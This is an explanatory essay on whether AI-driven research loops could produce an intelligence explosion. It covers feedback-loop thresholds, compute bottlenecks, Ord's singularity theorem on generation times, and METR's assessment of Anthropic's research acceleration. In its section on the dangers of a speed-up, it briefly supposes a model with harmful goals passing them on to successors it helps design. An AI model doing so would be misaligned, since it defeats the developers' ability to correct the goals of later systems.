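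A company needs roughly 15 per cent more efficiency to gain one ECI point. If the resulting AI doesn't raise research effort by about 15 per cent, the next point will take longer to reach. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

A rough check by Cunningham and colleagues puts the productivity gain below the threshold. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic engineers told the company in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, and the true figure would be lower if, as Cunningham and colleagues think,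 the engineers overestimated the gain.

They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. If we put these figures into the same calculation, the loop looks much weaker:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Falls short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
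| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7 |

To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) says the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He links this estimate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own example implies a factor of only 1.8. The two estimates can't both be right about the same loop, though Naam and Cunningham's group may still agree on how it works.

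With the other inputs unchanged, the model gives Naam's range if AI has made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. It gives nearly the same range if AI has made researchers two to four times as productive but their work is only a third of the research effort. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If researchers' work is also a third of the research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total effort by only about 60 per cent, and the loop falls short by a factor of about 5.

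Most of the disagreement about how close the loop is to sustaining itself may come from whether a writer counts the productivity of one person or of the whole laboratory. I think the lower estimate, for the whole laboratory, is closer to what the model requires, because the model uses total research effort and the engineers were asked about their own work.

Other corrections push the estimate up. The 9 per cent figure is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average about 19 per cent per point, and the loop's strength over that stretch would be 1.1. In one of the estimates they list, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would double the return to research and, together with a fourfold gain, put the loop's strength at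 about 1.2.

Yet the return to research may also be lower than 1. If research inputs have grown faster than threefold a year, companies are gaining less efficiency per unit of research input than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They see no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to fizzle out, and they can't rule out a long and rapid one. On the present numbers, the loop was probably below one on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but the numbers don't show whether it was still below one at the end of that period.

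*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model, in which AI gradually takes over more research tasks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over must both improve fast enough. Neither can make up for the other. If AI remained unable to do some of the tasks, people would still have to do them, and this would slow the research as a whole however efficiently AI did its share. If AI could do every task but needed a lot of computing power to do so, a fixed number of chips wouldn't produce much research.

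Tadepalli finds that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, but efficiency may or may not be. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. This is compatible with the 9 per cent calculation, which concerns how strong the loop has been so far, whereas Tadepalli asks whether recent trends are fast enough to produce an acceleration at all. The 49 per cent doesn't account for the chance that his model leaves out something important.

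### What outsiders can't measure

Almost half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result comes from the rate at which efficiency improves. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much computing power companies have used to train their models since 2024, so they can't confidently tell how much of the models' improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research. They also lack a breakdown of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Headcounts usually include sales and operations staff, who don't improve algorithms.

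Even a company with full access to its own accounts would struggle to measure the middle step, from capability to research effort. Ideally, it would randomly assign teams the new or old model and compare how much research they completed. Asking engineers how much faster they feel is easier, but it confuses their speed with the laboratory's progress, and people who enjoy a tool may overrate it.

### Computing power against labour

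Research also uses computing power, mainly to test ideas. If a million AIs doing research have to share the chips a thousand people used, most may spend their time waiting. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers may choose better experiments, or learn what they need from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu measure how easily labour can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and progress can accelerate on a fixed number of chips as long as λ and φ add up to more than 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, which limits what extra labour can achieve. For example, if the two matter equally and σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double the research effort. With σ below 1, an explosion would require φ to be above 1, in which case a fixed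 human staff could have caused one too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the companies responded by greatly increasing the computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

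In the first version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing power has become cheaper per unit, but the largest models have grown so quickly that each of these experiments costs more. In this version, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

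Data from the same companies and years thus support opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at full scale, and the data don't show whether they do. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. It would matter little if the true ratio were different but constant, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both estimates. The second would be distorted more, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant.

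Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The evidence is thin, so neither value of σ should change anyone's mind very much.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that experts disagree sharply about this. The best experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. If they expect hardly any more progress from doubling researchers alone but twice as much from doubling both, computing power is a bottleneck.

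Training is a separate bottleneck. Some algorithms save a lot of computing power in very large training runs but little in small ones. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the size of the training run limits how far better algorithms can raise capability, and beyond that limit the company needs more chips to benefit from them. Large numbers of AI researchers could then discover methods that nobody has the computing power to use. However, companies may have found mainly algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected to keep getting more chips. If they stopped getting more, they would have reason to look for algorithms that also help in smaller runs.

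Data may also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that in mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own data by inventing problems and keeping those whose answers pass a check. There is no quick way to check an AI's judgement about which line of research is worth a month's work.

### Loops through chips and the economy

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but better AI earns money, and that money buys more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI workers would help speed up production.

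*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, gives the general condition for such networks of loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' explanation, a researcher first lists everything that can accumulate, such as algorithms, chips for training, chips for experiments and data. For each pair, the researcher then estimates how much faster one grows when there is more of the other. The strength of the whole network is the dominant eigenvalue of the resulting grid of numbers, and the threshold is again one.

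In their version, the contributions of the loops add up, so several weak loops can be enough together. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, as in the fourfold case, loops through revenue and chips would need to add 0.44 to reach one. A loop through revenue and chips could exceed one even without better algorithms.

How quickly investment responds is crucial. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of course notes, gives a simple model in which additions to computing power depend on the AI's intelligence. If those additions rise less than proportionally to intelligence, growth fizzles out. If they rise proportionally, growth is exponential, and if they rise more than proportionally, it explodes.

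There is little evidence that these loops are strong in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The loop through a single AI company's budget is much easier to see, since AI companies' revenues have been growing about threefold a year. But investors fund most of these companies' spending because of what they expect AI to do later. If those expectations fell, the loop would weaken even if the AI kept improving.

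METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) relays the objection that the company's spending on computing power had grown even faster. Whether this matters depends on which loop someone claims to have found. Chips that a company buys are an outside input to a loop that includes only its software, but not to one that also includes its revenue and suppliers.

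### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. He says the growth they predict would be extraordinary, so they need extraordinarily good evidence, and that arguments like Good's and Chalmers's don't provide it. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) made the same demand in a 2018 blog post about Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

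Good left out the premise he needed, but how strong an argument must be depends on the claim. Someone who predicts that AI will be thousands of times more intelligent within a week needs a much stronger argument than someone who says the possibility deserves a government's attention. The second claim could be reasonable even if the loop has only a modest chance of sustaining itself.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical resources run out. All three points are well supported, but they don't settle whether the loop sustains itself. The models already include the first two, as a low φ and a low σ. In these models, harder ideas stop the acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, and we don't know whether it does. Physical limits will eventually end growth, but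 an AI could far surpass people before reaching them.

His remaining objection is that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the resources that produce it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady pace. CITP suspects that machine design works the same way. In its illustration, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A more intelligent machine then always gains more points per year than a less intelligent one, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling, and the total grows barely faster than a straight line. In the model's terms, the strength of this loop drops below one almost immediately.

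The chess example is a weaker objection than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic and the choice of scale cancels out of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Slow growth in intelligence on some scale therefore doesn't show that the loop can't sustain itself. To show that, we would have to know that the extra intelligence, however we measure it, adds too little to research to produce the next improvement.

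CITP's illustration would settle whether the loop sustains itself if machine design followed that equation. CITP finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but says we can't be sure.

I think Thorstad refutes the claim that an explosion follows from the idea of a self-improving machine, but he doesn't show that one won't happen. We can't tell from his general arguments whether a loop has a strength of 0.8 or 1.2. Finding out requires measurements of a kind that the companies haven't published.

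### Growth spurts

All these elasticities can change, so a loop may exceed one for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and give two reasons to expect it. First, some algorithms are close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can double its efficiency only once. Second, AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a company needs.

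In an invented example, training a model takes two processes. The first uses 4 units of computing power, and AI can't improve it. The second uses 96, and AI improves its efficiency at a percentage rate proportional to the square root of overall efficiency. Efficiency initially grows at 10 per cent a month.

| Month | Cost of second process | Total cost | Efficiency compared with the start | Monthly growth rate |
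|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 48 | 52 | 1.9 | 13% |
| 10 | 24 | 28 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 13 | 12 | 16 | 6.3 | 20% |
| 15 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 17 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 17% |
| 19 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 21 | 8% |

For the first 14 months, this is a self-sustaining acceleration by Cunningham and colleagues' definition, because nobody has added people or chips. But the first process, which made up little of the cost at the start, makes up most of it by the end. Even if the second process became free, efficiency could never exceed 25 times its starting level unless someone improved the first.

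*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts a similar pattern for AI in general, with periods of acceleration and a loop that could easily peter out. One spurt might also be followed by another. If AI learned to improve the first process in month 20, growth would pick up again.

By the strict definition, which requires capability to reach infinity, no growth spurt is an intelligence explosion, although real explosions also stop when they run out of fuel. By Chan and colleagues' definition, a spurt would count if it fitted years of progress into a few months. The spurt in the table wouldn't count, because it fitted only about 30 months of progress at the original pace into 20 months. But if the first process had required a thousandth of a unit instead of 4, the acceleration would have continued far longer and the spurt might well have qualified.

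An engineer in month 13 would have had trouble distinguishing these two cases by growth rate alone. She could have reported that efficiency had risen sixfold in 13 months, that its growth rate had doubled without additional staff or chips, and that a process AI couldn't improve now took up a quarter of the cost. The last fact would have helped her colleagues predict the next few months more than arguing over whether to call it an explosion.

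## Step four: tell an explosion from fast growth

A loop that sustains itself gets faster, but it doesn't follow that it will explode. The equation in step three hides the difference.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord distinguishes super-exponential growth from singular growth. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep. Only some super-exponential growth is singular, meaning that it approaches infinity at a finite time.

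### Where the infinity comes from

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the equation in step three comes down to this:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's ability or efficiency, k is a constant, and r is the sum of the exponents. In this equation, growth is super-exponential only when r is above 1, and the curve is then a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then tried exponents closer to 1 and found that they delay the infinity but don't prevent it. In his units, ability becomes infinite at time 1 if the exponent is 2, at time 10 if it is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01.

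The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues also reaches infinity in finite time, because all the doublings after the ninth together take less than two more months. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they regard this infinity as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction.

Economists raise ability, A, to a power for convenience, and Ord considers other equations. His main example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of ability. The table compares it with two powers of A. In each column, ability starts at 2 and the constant is set so that the first doubling takes 12 months.

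| Doubling | Growth proportional to A | Growth proportional to A log A | Growth proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 to 8 | 12 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 8 to 16 | 12 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 16 to 32 | 12 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 32 to 64 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 24 months |

In the middle column, every doubling is shorter than the last, and the hundredth takes only about five days, so growth is super-exponential. But the times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so ability is finite on every date. A thousand doublings take about ten years, and a million take about twenty.

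The same addition works for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small step in ability, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from a starting level A₀ takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that ability becomes infinite at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For this to happen, f(A) also has to stay above zero as ability rises, or ability would stop growing.

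Curves other than hyperbolas also meet the condition, although Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth leads to a true singularity. If f(A) is e^A, for instance, ability grows more slowly than any hyperbola as it nears the singularity, but it still reaches infinity in finite time. If f(A) is A times the square of log A, ability also reaches infinity in finite time, but it grows faster than any hyperbola.

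Ord argues that A log A growth could arise quite naturally, even though it occupies a very narrow range between exponential and singular growth. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they share their results. Multiplying the two gives A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that harder ideas or crowding could easily move growth outside that range, and that the possibility would matter little if improvement really were continuous.

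### Improvement comes in generations

The equations so far assume that any improvement in AI immediately speeds up further improvement. In practice, someone or something has to build and deploy a new version before it can help make the next one. Microphone feedback also grows in steps, because sound takes time to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second. For AI, the length of a step is the loop's generation time.

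If each generation takes a fixed time, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Suppose a generation takes one year, and the first multiplies ability by ten, the second by a million, and the third by a far larger number. After five years there have been five finite gains, so ability is finite. The same is true after fifty years, or if a generation takes an hour, because only finitely many hours pass before any date. When Ord models growth proportional to A² in yearly steps instead of continuously, ability grows as a double exponential and no longer reaches infinity in finite time.

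To reach infinity by a certain date, a loop has to complete infinitely many generations before then, so its generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Moravec worked on this question around 2000. Suppose the first generation of machines takes 24 months to design the second, and the nth generation works n times as fast as the first. The generations then take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and so on. Ten of them take almost six years, a thousand take about fifteen, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, the generations take 24, 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and so on, and infinitely many fit into 40 months.

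Ord's Singularity Theorem states that growth in generations is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to an infinite total.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite ability. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises above a certain level. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date, and their gains raise ability past every level by then.

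If a loop fails one condition, its growth isn't singular, however easily it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies ability by 2^A, which soon produces numbers beyond ordinary notation, but the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, so growth isn't singular. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to ability, but the times shrink slightly faster than 1/n, so growth is singular.

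The second case shows that whether growth is "singular" may have little to do with how large it gets. Suppose ability starts at 100, successive generations add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the generation time starts at 24 months and halves each time. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite at month 48. But after a hundred generations it has reached only about 105, and the next generation would have to take about as long as light takes to cross the nucleus of a heavy atom, so any real version of this process would stop within a few per cent of where it began.

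### Generation time and doubling time

Reports of AI progress usually give doubling times, which combine the length of a loop with the size of its gain. A loop that takes one second and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

For example, a company releases one model a year. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second 4 times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. These doubling times match the A² column of the table, which reaches infinity after 24 months. But after four years, this company's AI is only about 33,000 times as good as at the start, and it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever. Someone who knew only the doubling times couldn't tell the two cases apart. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report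 their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

In the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff, successive doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many occur by month 48. Each generation doubles ability, so the generation time here equals the doubling time.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed slower rates and included money. The cost of computing halves every four years in his model, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If a year's budget would buy, at the initial price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. He noted that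 infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

Now suppose that no doubling in the simpler version can take less than a month, perhaps because nobody can make and install new chips any faster.

| Doubling | Ability compared with the start | Complete, without a floor | Complete, with a one-month floor |
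|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | month 24 | month 24 |
| 3rd | 8 | month 42 | month 42 |
| 5th | 32 | month 46.5 | month 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 | month 47.25 | month 47.5 |
| 10th | 1,024 | month 47.95 | month 51.5 |
| 18th | about 262,000 | 8 minutes before month 48 | month 59.5 |

The floor makes no difference for almost four years. At month 48, when ability would have become infinite without the floor, it is 64 times its starting level. By month 59.5, after 18 doublings, it is about 262,000 times its starting level. Without the floor, the eighteenth doubling would have taken eight minutes.

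This growth has no settled name. It isn't singular, and it isn't super-exponential by Ord's definition, since it never overtakes an exponential that doubles every week. "Exponential" is correct after month 46.5 but omits the earlier acceleration. The growth isn't an intelligence explosion by the strict definition, but it would count as one for Chan and colleagues, because each year now brings twelve doublings, which would have taken 24 years at the original pace. Genewein and colleagues note that people commonly call the outcome of a rapid takeoff "the Singularity" even when the growth has no mathematical singularity.

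### Four phases

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely. Some loops take decades, such as finding a successor to the technology that prints today's most advanced chips, while developing better methods for a model's initial training takes months. AI may shorten each loop a great deal, but he expects every improvement to still take some minimum time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which builds a delay into a different model, also concludes that the delay becomes the limit as research speeds up, although trouble coordinating the work or dividing it into parallel parts may slow progress sooner.

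If every generation also improves ability by the same percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work. Generations get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Ability grows exponentially again, at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

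The second phase might follow a singular equation closely for a while. If the first generation took a year and each one after it took 10 per cent less time than the last, the equation would give infinitely many generations in ten years. It would fit well until generations got close to the shortest time they could take, and then it would quickly become useless.

Growth stops accelerating when the third phase begins, but it remains fast. In the example with the one-month floor, this happens in month 46.5, and ability increases 4,096-fold over the next twelve months. An engineer could truthfully report that acceleration had ended, but the report might sound more reassuring than it should.

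Ord's phases depend on assumptions about both the generation time and the size of each generation's gain. If each generation added a fixed amount of ability, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its floor. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential even with the floor in place.

### What a few months of growth can tell us

Ord points out that if monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. The first three months look like the beginning of an explosion, and someone who knew only the usual equation would conclude that the growth was singular, but the three figures don't fit that equation. A hyperbola that matches the first two months exactly reaches infinity before the third is over, so growth of only 30 per cent in the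 third month rules it out.

But those three figures don't determine the fourth. Two companies could each have an AI that improves at a rate proportional to A² until its ability reaches 1,000. Above that level, the first company's AI follows the same rule, while the second's grows by a fixed percentage. Only the first is heading for infinity, but even perfect measurements would be identical at both companies until ability reached 1,000. At a third company, ability could grow linearly up to 1,000 and at a rate proportional to A² after that. This AI is also heading for infinity, although its early results look harmless.

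Longer records have the same limitation, because both of the theorem's conditions concern sums of infinitely many terms. Changing the first thousand generation times to any other finite numbers would not affect whether their total over all generations is finite. So no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless we assume an equation for the rest of the growth.

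In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve described the past well, but its prediction was wrong. A hyperbola was still a reasonable choice, since the economist Michael Kremer later found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over very long periods.

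An explosion is also easy to mistake for fast growth. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a case in which computers do all the research that makes computers faster. Their speed rises toward infinity, but partway along the curve it "might be mistaken for exponential".

Near the borderline, explosive and exponential growth differ too little to measure. Suppose one system grows exponentially, increasing 2.72-fold in the first year. A second starts at the same rate but follows the usual equation with an exponent of 1.01. The second is ahead by half a per cent after one year and by 14 per cent after five. The second reaches infinity in year 100, while the first never does. Current measures of AI ability can't detect the half a per cent difference, even if people agreed on which measure to use.

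Ord still treats a strong loop as evidence for an explosion and a weak one as evidence against, but he wants people to also consider whether the loop is getting stronger, and how quickly and how far its generation time can fall. Fast growth alone is weaker evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop amplifies itself, since ability can also rise quickly for other reasons.

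### Do quick changes escape the limit?

An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the instructions and code around a model, in seconds. The theorem still applies, because a few seconds is still a minimum, but it is much less reassuring, because ability could grow so much that it wouldn't matter that it was finite. A loop that doubled ability every minute would complete 1,440 doublings in a day, multiplying ability by a number with 434 digits.

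Ord's more important claim is that such loops soon run out of improvements. He thinks a scaffold accounts for only a tiny fraction of what makes AI good at research, so an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would make some progress and then stall unless the model changed too. He doesn't test this judgement. The experiments in step one mostly support him, though they are small. They also show that a change may take far longer to test than to write. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own tools, needed about two weeks for 80 rounds, or roughly four hours each.

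A related objection is that real loops overlap. A company can work on its next model while the current one is in training, and many small changes may reach users in between, so there are no clear generations to count. Ord answers with an equation in which today's progress depends on the ability AI had some fixed time ago. If the delay is three months, progress over the next three months depends only on abilities AI already has. Those are finite, so ability three months from now will be finite too, and the same reasoning applies to the following three months. Overlap therefore doesn't remove the limit, but if the loops have different delays, the limit is set by the shortest one that keeps producing gains.

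Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, examines the slowest common step. Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. Davidson estimates that without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

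This assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over. Davidson also tries a case in which full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
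|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In Davidson's calculations, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, but it still reaches infinity. This doesn't contradict Ord, because neither calculation includes a minimum time for retraining. In the first, training runs can keep getting shorter forever. In the second, the company trains its AI continuously and the improved AI goes straight to work. If a training run could never take less than a week, a loop that depended on retraining couldn't reach infinity. The first calculation also assumes that a company can halve the training time by halving the computation, which requires it to spread training over enough chips at once. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

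Davidson leaves out improvements that don't need a new model, such as better tools, further training of an existing model and cheaper ways of running it. He thinks they might allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining. Ord expects quick improvements to run out soon unless the slower parts of AI development also advance. Neither has measured how far a company could get with a fixed model, which matters more for the next few years than whether the curve goes to infinity.

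### A tenfold speed-up

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He still finds an explosion credible, and he doesn't think fast progress would be safe just because there wasn't one.

Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. If progress without AI would have followed a curve A(t), progress with AI follows A(10t). If A(t) is exponential, so is A(10t), with no singularity and a growth rate that doesn't keep rising. But every calendar year brings a decade of the progress people would have made without AI.

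Ord sees four dangers even in a temporary speed-up. AI may accelerate work on its abilities more than work on safety or governance, leaving people less prepared for each new ability. A model with harmful goals might pass them on to the successors it helps design. Society could lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems if five years of progress happened in one. The first company to speed up could also gain an overwhelming lead. At ten times the normal pace, a rival that reached each stage one year later would be ten years of ordinary progress behind.

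## A worked case: what was reported in 2025 and 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The press reported that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one, and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR concluded roughly this, but with a lot of uncertainty, and the public can't see most of the evidence. METR calls its access to the company's data unprecedented, so this is the best case for trying the four steps.

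### Who did the measuring

Anthropic asked METR for the assessment. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

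They saw much of the information that outsiders lacked in step three. The excerpts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mention scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, computing power for training, headcount, spending on AI agents and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

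So the public mainly has the opinions of people who saw the evidence, and they didn't all agree. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the headline figure is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project. According to thezvi, they hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes their judgement slightly more credible.

### What improves what

In this case, the system that improves itself is a company, Anthropic, whose researchers use Claude models to make the next Claude models. Staff told METR that AI speeds up this work mainly by assisting them, not by contributing on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

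It would therefore be more accurate to say that Anthropic's researchers, with a great deal of help from Claude, are improving Claude faster than they used to. "Claude is improving itself" is a poor description because it leaves out the researchers.

### How the pace doubled

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

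The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on which models and benchmarks go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the speed-up an artefact, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does.

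Scores on this kind of index rise along a roughly straight line. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez describes the line for Anthropic's models as becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. As step four explained, we can infer little about what follows from a single change of pace. The line might stay straight at its new slope, or it might keep getting steeper.

Even the change of slope isn't obvious from public models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at those could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise the same as before. The unreleased models count against this, but outsiders can't test them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

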